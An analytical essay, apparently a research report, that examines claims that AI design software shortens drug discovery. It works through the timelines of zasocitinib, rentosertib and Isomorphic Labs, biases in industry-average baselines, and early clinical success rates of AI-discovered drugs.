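| IND to start of Phase IIb | Nov 2019 – Aug 2021 | 21 | 11% |
| Phase IIb, to main results | Aug 2021 – Nov 2022 | 15 | 8% |
| Phase IIb results to expected FDA decision | Nov 2022 – Mar 2027 | 52 | 28% |
| Whole path | | 185 | 100% |

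The total is more than 15 years, nearly two years longer than the model's average. The stages after the IND account for 88 months, against 96 in the model, so zasocitinib went through human testing at close to the ordinary pace. The extra time came from the work before the IND.

Yet the same drug can also look fast if the count starts at the change of binding site. The team had its candidate within two years of that change, less than half the 54 months in the model. The work from the choice of TYK2 to the IND took eight years, compared with five and a half in the model.

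Part of the gap between two years and eight arises because one period ends at the candidate and the other at the IND. A fair comparison requires the date of the change of site, which the investor's post doesn't give. On its website, Schrödinger dates its collaboration with Nimbus to 2016. That can't be literally true, because the companies were screening molecules for TYK2 together in 2011, and Schrödinger's Ramy Farid had helped found Nimbus in 2009. Most likely, serious work on the new site began in 2016. A candidate would then have followed by about 2018, leaving about a year for safety studies before the IND.

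| Start | Finish | Months | Months in the model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site, about 2016 | Candidate | under 24 | 54 | over 2.2 |
| New site, about 2016 | IND | 35 to 46 | 66 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Choice of TYK2, autumn 2011 | IND | 97 | 66 | 0.7 |

A speedup below one means the work took longer than average. The choice of start date also changes discovery's apparent share of the timeline. Work before the IND takes up 52% of the time to the expected FDA decision if the count starts in autumn 2011, but only about 32% if it starts in mid-2016.

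There is a fair argument for the later start, because a conventional drug company might have recorded the work on the catalytic site as a failed project and the work on the new site as a separate, successful one. The model treats failures the same way, lowering the pass rate without changing the length of each stage. But a company that reports the two-year figure should then count the earlier attempt as a failure. Otherwise the lost years affect neither its average time nor its success rate.

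Why those years were lost matters for forecasts about better AI. Simulation could estimate how well a molecule would bind to either site, but it didn't reveal early on that the first site was a poor choice. A more capable AI scientist might have seen sooner that four near-identical pockets would cause trouble, since the resemblance was already known. But the investor credits the change of plan to a growing understanding of how TYK2's structure relates to its function, and genetic evidence for the target was also still building up. Some of that knowledge had to come from experiments, so an AI scientist in 2011 could probably have saved several of the lost years but not all.

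### Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed

Articles about AI drug discovery often include zasocitinib, although its designers relied mainly on physics. The method that the investor singles out is free energy perturbation, which predicts whether a small change to a molecule will make it bind more tightly. Software first simulates the atoms of molecule A inside the protein and turns A into molecule B in many tiny steps, adding up the energy each step costs. It then repeats the transformation with the molecule in water, away from the protein. The difference between the two totals shows which molecule the protein prefers:

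**change in binding energy = energy of A → B in the protein − energy of A → B in water**

A negative result means that B binds more tightly. The energy difference between two states doesn't depend on the route between them, so the software can use an impossible route, such as turning one atom into another, if that is easier to compute.

Machine-learning models instead learn from measured examples of molecules binding to proteins, then predict how strongly a new pair will bind. Mansour and Sukkarieh put the typical error at 0.8 to 1.0 kilocalories per mole for free energy perturbation and 1.0 to 1.3 for learned models. An error of one kilocalorie per mole means the predicted binding strength is off by a factor of about five. Free energy perturbation takes 12 to 48 hours of computing for each compound, while a trained model takes milliseconds.

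Learned models are also less accurate on proteins unlike those in their training data. When models are trained mainly on kinases, their error grows by a further 0.3 to 0.7 kilocalories per mole on other kinds of protein or on allosteric sites, which are away from the active site. Zasocitinib binds at an allosteric site, so such a model might have predicted its binding poorly.

If "AI" means software that learns from data, zasocitinib is hard to call AI-designed, and the investor's post describes the discovery engine as "in silico" rather than as AI. Under a looser definition, which counts any program that replaces some of a chemist's guesses and experiments, an AI-designed drug could win approval in March 2027. If only learned models count, rentosertib would have to wait until September 2030, even if its trial succeeds and runs on schedule.

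The label matters less for the narrower question of how much time computers can save. For both drugs, the software was good at proposing or ranking molecules, and the searches were quick once the team had settled on a suitable target and site. The physics-based method may even be the more useful example for judging claims of compressed progress, because cheaper computing and learned shortcuts can make it faster without any new data on the protein.

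### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Alphabet founded Isomorphic in 2021 under Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind and later shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold. Isomorphic's main tool is IsoDDE, a collection of models that predict how proteins and molecules fit together and how tightly they bind. In October 2026 the company's president, Max Jaderberg, published a review of its first five years. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered the review in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026), reporting that IsoDDE can search for molecules in days where older methods needed years.

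The first human trial, by contrast, has been delayed. Isomorphic originally expected to start testing a drug in people by the end of 2025, and then by the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026, six weeks before the second deadline, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and described positive preclinical results that were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but did not report dosing anyone. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, wrote that the money would help the company as it tries to bring medicines to the clinic. The next day, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) described the company as still preparing to do so.

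A table of stages like those for the other two drugs isn't possible for Isomorphic, because its funding announcement describes its cancer and immune disease programs as a group, without the dates on which it chose a particular target or nominated a particular candidate. The only firm interval is the company's age, about five years.

Five years without a trial is not slow by industry standards, though it sounds slow next to a search that takes days. In the model, getting from the choice of a target to the start of Phase I takes 66 months, and Isomorphic also had to hire its staff and build its models. Insilico, founded in 2014, took about seven years to get rentosertib into its first volunteer. Isomorphic could miss its deadline by a year and still reach that stage faster than Insilico did.

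We also can't learn much yet from the company's wealth. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, but $7.1 billion of that came in May and November 2026, too late to have affected the first five years. The company says it will spend part of the new money on building its ability to run clinical development, which suggests that it concentrated on design first and that some of the delay reflects its own priorities.

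Still, the missed date is informative, because Isomorphic knew its own software and projects and was forecasting a step that was supposed to be close. If design were the main thing holding up a first trial, a company that can search in days should have had time to spare. The other steps are choosing the right biology, making and testing the molecules, completing the animal safety studies and preparing a trial, and Isomorphic appears to have underestimated how long some of them would take.

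If Isomorphic doses its first volunteer in December 2026 and its drug then moves at the model's pace, the drug would reach the market in December 2034, about 13 years after the company began.

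## Why comparisons with industry averages can mislead

Companies usually report AI's speedup as the ratio of an industry average time to the time their own projects took. This can exaggerate what AI did. The average may cover more work than the AI figure, or include kinds of slow projects that the AI figure leaves out. The AI team may also have had an easier problem, more money or more staff. These errors multiply, so three errors that each inflate the speedup by 30% would together more than double it.

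### Clocks that start or stop at different events

Exscientia used the same baseline figures for two different intervals. In a slide presentation, *Re-energising Small Molecule Drug Discovery by Centaur Chemist*, Tanaka (2018) said a typical project needs five years and 2,500 compounds to get from an idea to a candidate, citing Paul and colleagues. A year later, in *Re-energizing Small Molecule Drug Discovery with Centaur Chemist*, Tanaka (2019) gave the same figures for the shorter interval from hit to candidate. In Paul and colleagues' model, that interval takes 42 months, so a five-year baseline inflates any speedup by 43%.

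Such mistakes can also make a company look slower. GeneOnline counts Recursion's 17 months from the target but compares them with the 42-month industry average, which starts at the hit. The same article gives the industry's typical number of compounds as 5,000 or more, at least twice the industry figure of 2,500 in Recursion's annual results.

Recursion has also compared one drug, REC-1245, with the industry average in two different ways. In October 2024 Chris Gibson, then its chief executive, said the project had gone from new target biology to a candidate in under 18 months, "nearly twice the speed of the industry average", according to GEN's *Recursion's Fast-Track Road to Therapeutics Using AI-Based Maps of Biology*. Recursion later called the 18 months less than half of the industry average. Gibson's comparison implies an average of about three years or less, and the later one implies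 an average of more than three years. The endpoint also changed, from the candidate to the studies needed for an IND.

Other writers often report these timelines as ending at a later stage than they did. CPHI Online's *OCD drug candidate created by AI ready for clinical trials* (2020) said that DSP-1181 reached Phase I in less than 12 months, although Exscientia and Sumitomo had claimed this time only for exploratory research. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, wrote that rentosertib went from target discovery to Phase II in about 18 months. The 18 months ended at nomination, and Phase IIa began 44 months after the search for a target started. The model allows 84 months to the start of Phase II, so the speedup is 1.9 using the correct time, rather than 4.7 using the wrong one.

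Even a company that reports its dates accurately has to decide when a project began. Zasocitinib's timeline is shorter or longer than the industry average depending on which of two start dates one uses.

### Where the averages come from

The most common baseline is 4.5 years, which Exscientia credits to Paul and colleagues. Insilico uses the same figure, and RTTNews' *Insilico Medicine Debuts on HKEX as First AI-Driven Biotech Under Chapter 8.05* repeated it when the company listed its shares in Hong Kong. The companies are probably all quoting one model from 2010, so their agreement shouldn't be taken as independent confirmation.

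Estimates from other sources are similar, though they cover different work. *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target* (Bunnage, 2011) uses data from the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum to put "preclinical research" at about four years out of more than 13. It isn't clear whether those four years end at nomination or at the first trial. Boehringer Ingelheim's *How we discover our innovative medicines* (2023) gives four to five years for discovery, but this includes finding and validating the target, which the model leaves out.

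Longer baselines generally include the safety studies that come after nomination. *Molecule to Market* (Grom, 2010) gives an average of 6.5 years for discovery and preclinical testing together. NVIDIA says the preclinical work on rentosertib would have taken up to six years by traditional methods. Either figure might be a suitable comparison for a project timed up to its IND, but not for one timed only to nomination.

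Insilico Medicine has also compared its usual 12 to 18 months with "2.5 to 4-plus years". The origin of the lower figure, 2.5 years, is unclear, but it equals the model's time from target to lead, which does not include lead optimisation.

The table shows how fast a 13-month project looks against each baseline.

| Baseline | Source | Work covered | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | Insilico Medicine, low end | Up to nomination | 2.3 |
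| 3.5 years | GeneOnline, on Recursion | Target to candidate | 3.2 |
| About 4 years | Bunnage | Preclinical research | 3.7 |
| 4 to 5 years | Boehringer Ingelheim | Discovery, including the search for a target | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| 4.5 years | Exscientia and RTTNews | Target to candidate | 4.2 |
| 5 years | Tanaka | Idea to candidate, later hit to candidate | 4.6 |
| Up to 6 years | NVIDIA | All preclinical steps for rentosertib | Up to 5.5 |
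| 6.5 years | Grom | Discovery and preclinical testing | 6.0 |

The 4.5-year baseline is the easiest to defend because its source and two end points are known, but it is old. The projects behind it ran before 2010, and chemists who don't use AI have since gained better ways to determine protein structures and more contract laboratories to choose from. A conventional team starting today might need less than 4.5 years, or more if the remaining targets are harder. Comparing AI projects with a 2010 average attributes the effects of every other change since then to AI.

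### Finished projects and unfinished ones

Drug searches vary enormously in length, even among equally good teams. Svennebring and Wikberg (2013), in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery*, point out that the time to a first candidate can be anything from a few years upward, and that some projects never find one. Their simplest model divides the search into equal periods and gives the team the same chance, p, of finding a candidate in each. The chance of first succeeding in period n is then:

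**(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p**

If every team had a 20% chance of success in each year of its search, the average search would last five years, but a fifth of the teams would succeed in their first year and about a third would still have nothing after five. The quickest teams would be faster only by luck. Real projects are less random, and Svennebring and Wikberg expect a team's chance of success to rise as it learns, but search times would still vary widely.

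Anyone who looks only at the fastest projects will see a speedup that doesn't exist. Suppose ten equally skilled teams use the same conventional methods and take 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 54, 60, 72, 90 and 114 months to nominate a candidate. Their average is 54 months, the same as the industry's. If only the three fastest teams issue press releases, readers will see an average of 24 months and conclude that these teams work more than twice as fast as the industry average.

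| Projects counted | Average, in months | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 54 | 1.0 |
| Those finished within four years | 30 | 1.8 |
| Those finished within three years | 27 | 2.0 |
| The fastest three | 24 | 2.3 |

The middle rows show that this can happen even if nobody hides anything. A company that averages every project it has finished in its first three years will seem twice as fast as it is, because its slow projects are still running. Rapid growth makes the problem worse, since most of the projects are recent and only the quickest of those can have finished. Exscientia was in this position when it published its seven-project average in April 2022, having added 11 programs in a year.

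Leaving out failures is a smaller problem for this ratio, because the model's stage lengths leave them out too. But a company can shorten its average by dropping slow projects, and the only sign would be that a smaller share of its projects reach nomination.

Scannell, writing for the OECD about productivity in drug research, compares the business to a lottery in which companies attract attention after they win. Their later results tend to fall back towards the industry average. The AI companies' figures show some of this. Exscientia's early headline figures were a year or less, and the later averages are somewhat longer, though still well below 54 months.

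### Familiar targets and familiar molecules

An industry average mixes easy problems with hard ones, and the first AI projects tended to tackle easier ones. For example, DSP-1181 activates the serotonin receptor 5-HT1A, which chemists had studied for decades. In *AI drug discovery*, CAS, an organisation that catalogues the world's published chemical substances, examined how new the first three AI-designed molecules to enter trials were. It compared their shapes, meaning roughly the arrangement of rings and the chains that link them, with those of known drugs. The companies had not disclosed the exact structures, so CAS worked from patents and Exscientia's prospectus.

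All three molecules specifically claimed in one DSP-1181 patent had the same shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic that American regulators approved in 1967. The patent also gave test results for 38 molecules, of which 58% had haloperidol's shape and another 21% had a shape found in 28 other approved drugs. For DSP-0038, a second drug from Exscientia and Sumitomo, 78% of 194 molecules had the shapes of approved drugs. No approved drug shared the shape of EXS-21546, but other experimental molecules for the same target did, including several that Janssen described in patents from the late 2000s.

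CAS concluded that human chemists would more than likely have identified the same molecules from the existing literature. This doesn't establish how long they would have taken, and software could save time even on a familiar molecule. The patents also show only some of the compounds Exscientia made, including 38 of about 350 for DSP-1181. But the finding weakens the comparison with an average project, which may start without a known drug to imitate.

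Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis who writes a blog for *Science*, thought Exscientia's system had probably taken a few months off the usual process for DSP-1181, according to *AI Tackles OCD*, an article from the newsletter The Batch. If "a few" means three to six, a conventional team with the same head start would have needed 15 to 18 months, so AI sped up the work by a factor of 1.25 to 1.5, rather than the 4.5 that the companies' comparison suggests. This is one outsider's opinion of one project, but it shows how much of an apparent gain could come from the choice of problem.

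Rentosertib is a better test, because nobody had developed a TNIK drug for lung fibrosis. But its chemistry also built on earlier work, since cancer researchers had already published TNIK inhibitors and crystal structures of the protein. Insilico's software could therefore use known inhibitors and a known binding pocket to design new molecules. The link between TNIK and fibrosis was the newer part of the project.

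The model gives a rough estimate of how much time a head start saves. A team that begins with published hits can skip the 12 months from target to hit, which reduces the baseline from 54 months to 42. A team that begins with good published leads can skip another 18 months, leaving only the 24 months of lead optimisation. A 13-month project is 4.2 times faster than the full baseline, but 3.2 times faster than the 42-month baseline and 1.8 times faster than the 24-month one. Few projects save all of that time, because the company still needs a molecule that competitors haven't patented.

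Familiar targets were common across the industry. More than 60% of the targets disclosed by 24 companies built around AI as of 2021 were enzymes such as kinases, and many others were receptors of well-known types. Only about a quarter of the companies' projects had a disclosed target, so the share across all projects may differ. But AI-designed molecules for the proteins SHP2, WRN and MALT1 were among the first for those targets to reach human trials or the safety studies before them. Not all kinases are familiar, either. Bunnage noted in 2011 that researchers had concentrated on a small subset of the more than 500 kinases in humans.

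Companies had good reasons to begin with well-studied proteins. These proteins come with data to train models on, and failures are easier to interpret when the target isn't in doubt. But the fastest results therefore come from the conditions that suit the software best, and they may not carry over to a protein with no known structure or inhibitors.

Bunnage describes a "druggability trap" in which chemists are drawn to proteins that a small molecule can readily reach, and push projects forward despite weak evidence linking the protein to the disease. Such a project can produce a candidate quickly and then fail in patients. He argued that choosing better targets would do more than anything else to improve the industry's productivity, even if the choice took longer. Most AI companies would not count that extra time because they start measuring after the target is chosen, so careful selection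 can leave the reported figure unchanged or even improve it.

### Money, staff and urgency

Some of the fastest drug projects of the decade did not depend on AI design. Pfizer began work on nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid, in the spring of 2020. It dosed the first volunteers early in 2021, and American regulators authorised the pill for emergency use that December. Pfizer took about 11 months to reach the first trial and 21 to reach the market, compared with 66 and 162 in the model. That is roughly six times and nearly eight times as fast, a far larger speedup than AI companies have reported over the same intervals. Pfizer's chemists used computer modelling, but the molecule came mainly from conventional medicinal chemistry.

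Nirmatrelvir had other advantages. Pfizer had already made a compound against the related SARS virus in the early 2000s. The company could spend almost without limit and overlap stages that normally follow one another, and patients were easy to find in a pandemic. An emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than a full approval. Nirmatrelvir is an extreme case that people remember because it succeeded, so it can't serve as a normal baseline. But comparing it with the industry average would credit AI with a sixfold speedup that mostly had other causes.

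Staffing can have a large effect on less urgent projects too. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, simulated a research department in which a stage that takes a year with a full team takes two years with half a team. High-priority projects get their chemists and biologists first, and the department may drop weaker projects to free up staff. Yu assumed the doubling rather than measuring it, and adding people to a full team doesn't speed up the work further. But it is a reasonable guess at how much faster a company's top-priority project might move than a neglected one at the same company.

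Company size may also affect speed. In Yu's simulation, scientists in larger groups spend less of their time on research because they have more meetings and more reports to write. Many AI drug companies are small, have a few projects that investors watch closely, and need quick results to prove that their software works. A small company without AI might share most of these traits, so it would be a better comparison than an average based on large drug companies.

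A small company can act like a larger one by paying contract laboratories to make and test molecules instead of waiting for its own staff or equipment. The Chinese contractor Medicilon says it has helped Insilico prepare AI-designed molecules for investigational new drug (IND) applications since 2021. According to BiopharmaTrend's *Insilico Medicine makes third bid for Hong Kong IPO*, Insilico spent more than $90 million a year on research and development, and the total fell partly because it spent less on outside contractors. Any well-funded company can hire the same laboratories, whether or not it uses AI.

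### Why luck is not enough to explain the record

The AI companies' strongest answer to all this is that they have repeated their results. The slowest of Insilico's 22 candidates took 18 months, while only one of the ten projects in the invented group finished within that time. If real conventional projects vary about as much, a company with no speed advantage would have to start around 220 to get 22 that fast. At about $95 million a year, four years of Insilico's research spending would come to $380 million, or $1.7 million for each of the 220 projects. That is about what the company spent on finding rentosertib alone, and it would leave nothing for trials, software or salaries elsewhere. Insilico therefore can't simply have picked the winners from a huge hidden collection.

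Unfinished projects don't explain the result either. Insilico counted nominations over four years, long enough for searches of 30 or 36 months to appear if they started early in the period, but none did. The company might still have abandoned slow projects, and the share of started projects that reached nomination would settle this. Even if it did, being able to tell within 18 months whether a project deserves to continue is useful.

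The growth of the industry is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. From 2010 to 2021, the combined pipeline of 20 AI-based companies grew by about 36% a year, reaching some 160 projects in discovery or preclinical testing and 15 drugs in trials. CAS gives the same figures for the pipeline's size. The 20 largest drug companies had disclosed about 330 early-stage projects, so the AI companies had built up about half as many in a few years. However, large companies keep many early projects secret, while new companies like to publicise theirs. The large companies also had about 430 drugs in Phase I alone.

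A count of projects measures only throughput, and it can vary by chance. Yu's simulation predicts that candidates will arrive in clusters with quiet periods between them, even if nobody changes how they work. One productive year is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

Patents, papers and announcements provide a more direct check on speed. They show that several AI projects completed all of discovery and preclinical testing in under four years, compared with a historical five to six. Companies can't adjust these dates as easily as the start dates they report themselves, but a project may have begun well before its first public record. Based on the public dates, these projects were at least 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast as usual.

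A reasonable guess is that AI makes the search for a candidate about twice as fast. The simple comparison gives a speedup of 4.2, which falls to 3.2 if a typical AI project can begin with known hits, and to about two if better staffing and funding account for another factor of 1.5. The second adjustment is little more than a guess, and a sceptic could make it larger. Someone more impressed by the number of repeated successes could argue for a speedup of three.

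The choice between these estimates makes only a small difference to the compression claim. Doubling the speed of the search for a candidate would shorten the model's full path to 135 months, an overall speedup of 1.2 times. Quadrupling it would raise the overall speedup to 1.3 times.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would match each AI project with a conventional one from the same years. Their targets should be similarly difficult, judged by how many inhibitors and protein structures other researchers had published when work began. The teams should have similar budgets and access to contract laboratories, and equal priority within their companies. Ideally, one company would choose a set of targets and randomly assign them to teams with and without AI design software, so that managers couldn't give the promising ones to the team they wanted to succeed.

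The clock should start on the day a team commits to a target, and the company should record that date before anyone knows how the project will turn out. If the team later changes its approach, as Nimbus did with TYK2, the clock should keep running. Nomination is a convenient end point, but each company sets its own standard for it, so the study should also record the date of IND clearance, which a regulator decides.

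A comparison has to count every project, including those that fail and those still running. *The endless frontier*, a study of productivity in drug research, does this by following projects from the start of preclinical research and measuring what fraction the companies had discontinued after each number of years. It allows up to eight years for a project to end, so it concentrates on those that began before 2010 to keep recent projects from distorting the result.

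AI companies could learn something useful without waiting eight years. Instead of averaging finished projects, they could report the share of all the projects they started that had reached nomination after one year, two years and so on, counting at each point only projects started at least that long ago. Slow projects would then lower the figure from the beginning. The table applies this method to the invented group of ten projects and to a second group in which each project takes exactly half as long.

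| Time since start | Ordinary group, share with a candidate | Group twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% | 20% |
| 24 months | 20% | 50% |
| 36 months | 40% | 80% |
| 60 months | 70% | 100% |

The difference is visible after two years, although eight of the ten ordinary projects are still unfinished. With groups this small, some of the difference could be due to chance. If real projects vary as much as the invented ones, a standard statistical test would need about a dozen projects in each group to reliably detect a doubling of speed, and about 80 in each to detect a 30% improvement. AI companies have already nominated enough candidates for the smaller test. Large drug companies could supply the ordinary projects for comparison, since many of them use AI design on only some projects and have records of when each project started, what it cost and why it stopped.

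## What happened when AI-discovered drugs were tested in people

By 2026, enough AI-discovered drugs had been through early trials to give a first idea of how they perform. They seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs and Phase II about equally often, and there is little sign that their trials are shorter.

### The first count of successes and failures

Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly at BCG, published the first systematic count in 2024. They found that companies built around AI had put 75 molecules into trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 of these had completed Phase I, 21 of them successfully, according to the review article *Redefining drug discovery*. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten had completed Phase II, four of them successfully.

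| Phase | Completed | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 69 to 96% | 40 to 65% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17 to 69% | about 40% |

The intervals show which true success rates are reasonably compatible with such small counts. Luck probably doesn't explain the Phase I result. If the true rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more successes in 24 would happen only about once in 75 tries. The Phase II result is much less informative, since the true rate could be anywhere from under half the usual rate to 1.7 times that rate.

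"AI-discovered" and "success" are both looser terms than the table suggests. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that some companies call a drug AI-discovered when AI only helped to find a lead, and others when AI drove the whole search. Many of the reported outcomes also come from the companies themselves. Lopes and colleagues don't define success in Phase I, which can mean that the trial met its aims or that the company took the drug into Phase II. The definition matters for drugs like DSP-1181, which Niazi notes had a favourable safety profile in Phase I but went no further. Historical rates usually count a drug as a success only if it moved on, so if three of the 21 successes were like DSP-1181, the comparable rate would be 75%.

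The right baseline also depends on the disease. AI companies develop a disproportionate number of cancer drugs, which fail unusually often. Figures for 2017 to 2025 in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 35% of cancer drugs pass Phase I and 21% pass Phase II. Four successes in ten would be good by that standard. But AI companies have also tested drugs for eczema and schizophrenia, so the cancer rates would be too low a baseline for the whole group.

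Bender and colleagues, cited by Singhera and colleagues, raise a more serious objection. They argue that most AI-derived drugs act on well-understood biology and use familiar chemistry, which makes problems with safety or absorption less likely from the start. Conventionally discovered drugs for the same targets might also have passed Phase I more often than average. Nobody has made that comparison, so we don't know how much of the advantage is due to AI.

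### What later counts add

Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, describes a newer analysis by the IQVIA Institute, a research group that tracks the drug industry. The analysts compared AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs from companies of similar size, and counted a drug as AI-enabled only if they had verified that AI played a part. This is fairer than a comparison with an industry-wide average. The AI-enabled drugs had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for the other drugs. Their Phase II success rate was about the same as that of the other drugs. The group of AI-enabled drugs is still small, and too few of them have finished Phase III to analyse.

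Other updates provide less evidence about success rates. Niazi's 2025 review concluded that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I, two and a half times as many as in the 2024 count. However, the two studies may have used different definitions, and a drug can complete a trial without passing it.

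The gap between the phases makes sense because they test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, how quickly the body removes it, and whether enough reaches the blood. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats as a biological risk that AI has not yet reduced. According to Roland, most of the AI-enabled drugs came from programs that designed a molecule for a known target. Better design would help such a drug in Phase I but could not make it effective if the target were wrong.

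Insilico's attempt to predict trial results also suggests that targets matter most. Singhera and colleagues describe its program, inClinico, which estimates whether a drug will move from Phase II to Phase III. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on information about the target scored 0.84, and those based on the trial's design scored 0.58. The program then correctly forecast 79% of 17 later trials. Seventeen trials is a small test, and a program trained on past successes may favour targets that have worked before, which would make it least useful for new targets.

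Pushing weak drugs forward can also produce a high Phase I success rate, but more of them should then fail in Phase II. Roland takes the normal Phase II success rate as evidence that this isn't happening. That is reasonable, though a modest fall would be hard to see in such small groups.

### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial tested both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule. Doctors at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group (Insilico, *AI Meets IPF*). Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial was mainly meant to show whether patients could take the drug safely, according to Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026) in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Its secondary measurements included forced vital capacity, the volume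 of air a person can force out after a full breath.

The safety results were good. Few patients had serious side effects from treatment, and the rates were similar in all groups. Patients who stopped early did so mainly because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took the top dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. The difference of 119 mL would be impressive if confirmed, because existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline. But the 95% interval is 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Together these give a 95% interval of roughly −10 to 250 mL for the difference, so the trial couldn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by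 chance.

In groups this small, one patient can noticeably change the average. One person on placebo had two readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL. An error of that size shifts the average of 17 people by 35 mL, more than the fall in the placebo group. Insilico repeated the analysis without this patient and another with the same problem. It also found that blood levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue fell most at the top dose, which suggests the drug acts as intended. That makes a real benefit more likely, but the year-long Phase III trial will be the first proper test of it.

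### Drugs that companies stopped

Several of the best-known AI-discovered drugs have already failed or been abandoned. *AI in Drug Discovery* covers those from Recursion and BenevolentAI and one from Exscientia, and IntuitionLabs covers Schrödinger's.

| Drug | Company | Intended use | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Unclear, despite a favourable safety profile |
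| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | A competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness |
| Lead drug | BenevolentAI | Eczema | It did not work |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Limited efficacy |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Two deaths related to treatment |

Three of the five stopped because of doubts about efficacy, which is also the most common reason ordinary drugs fail. A quick search, such as the eight-month one for EXS-21546, can at least make such a failure happen sooner, so the company can spend its money on something else.

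Some entries provide little evidence about AI design. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that Recursion used AI to find new uses for existing compounds in its early pipeline. REC-994 was therefore more a test of Recursion's choice of disease than of its chemistry. Schrödinger relies heavily on physics-based simulation, including for zasocitinib. If zasocitinib counts as an AI success, Schrödinger's SGR-2921, halted in August 2025, should count as an AI failure.

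Some of these setbacks made investors doubt the whole field. In MedCity News (2023), the investor Andrew Hedin replied that every drug company faces the same risks and that nobody should have expected AI to succeed every time. At the historical Phase II success rate of about 40%, an ordinary group of drugs would be expected to have six failures in ten. That supports Hedin's point, but it also makes the failures hard to reconcile with claims that AI has already made drugs much more likely to work.

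### Why trials still take years

Across the industry, development times grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Roland attributes this to longer trials, with slow recruitment a critical factor, and to longer gaps between trials.

Recruitment is slow partly because few people take part. According to Singhera and colleagues, only 7.1% of adults with cancer join a trial, and poor recruitment accounts for 35.5% of the Phase II and III cancer trials that end early. AI can help find suitable patients by reading medical records, and in one study it cut screening work by 85%. But patients may live too far from a hospital running the trial or prefer not to join, and hospitals may lack the staff. Some trials also need patients who are rare. The American trial NCI-MATCH, which assigned cancer patients to drugs according to their tumours' mutations, screened about 6,000 people in 14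 months and could match only 18% to a treatment.

Once patients have joined a trial, doctors have to wait for outcomes. In trials of nintedanib, an approved drug for rentosertib's disease, Asian patients on placebo lost 218 mL of lung capacity a year and those on the drug lost 124 mL, according to *Long‐term treatment with nintedanib in Asian patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. That 94 mL difference would have been only about 22 mL after 12 weeks, which is easy to miss given the normal variation in breathing tests.

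AI may already save some time on trial paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that a finished trial's report takes an average of 83 days after the data are final. Novo Nordisk says it has cut one kind of trial documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, but nobody has independently replicated this or similar claims by other companies. Even if AI removed all 83 days from each of three trials, it would save only about eight months of the eight years from Phase I to launch in Paul and colleagues' model.

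### Amodei and Teslo on the one-year trial

On 13 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei (Fortune, 2026). Patel observed that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and added "let's say, they will take one year". He was speculating, and he could have meant each trial or the whole series. Some single trials already take a year or less, so the prediction is radical only if he meant the series, as his earlier estimate of one year from start to finish implies.

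Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused the chance that a trial succeeds, which depends on the drug, with how long the trial takes, which depends mostly on recruitment, regulation and the pace of the disease. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns to make trials cheaper and faster. She expects AI to produce better drugs but thinks they will still face the same delays.

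Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, especially in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against an average of 57.8% for all diseases. These better odds haven't made the trials quick. They enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because doctors have to wait for enough fractures to occur. Only two drugs for the disease are in late-stage development.

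Teslo also argues that slow trials hold back the AI. Models trained mainly on data from cells and animals can't predict with near certainty what will happen in people, so they need data from human trials. Improving them then means waiting for the next trial to finish. This is a problem for the idea that trials could become a formality, because researchers would need trial data to be confident enough to skip them.

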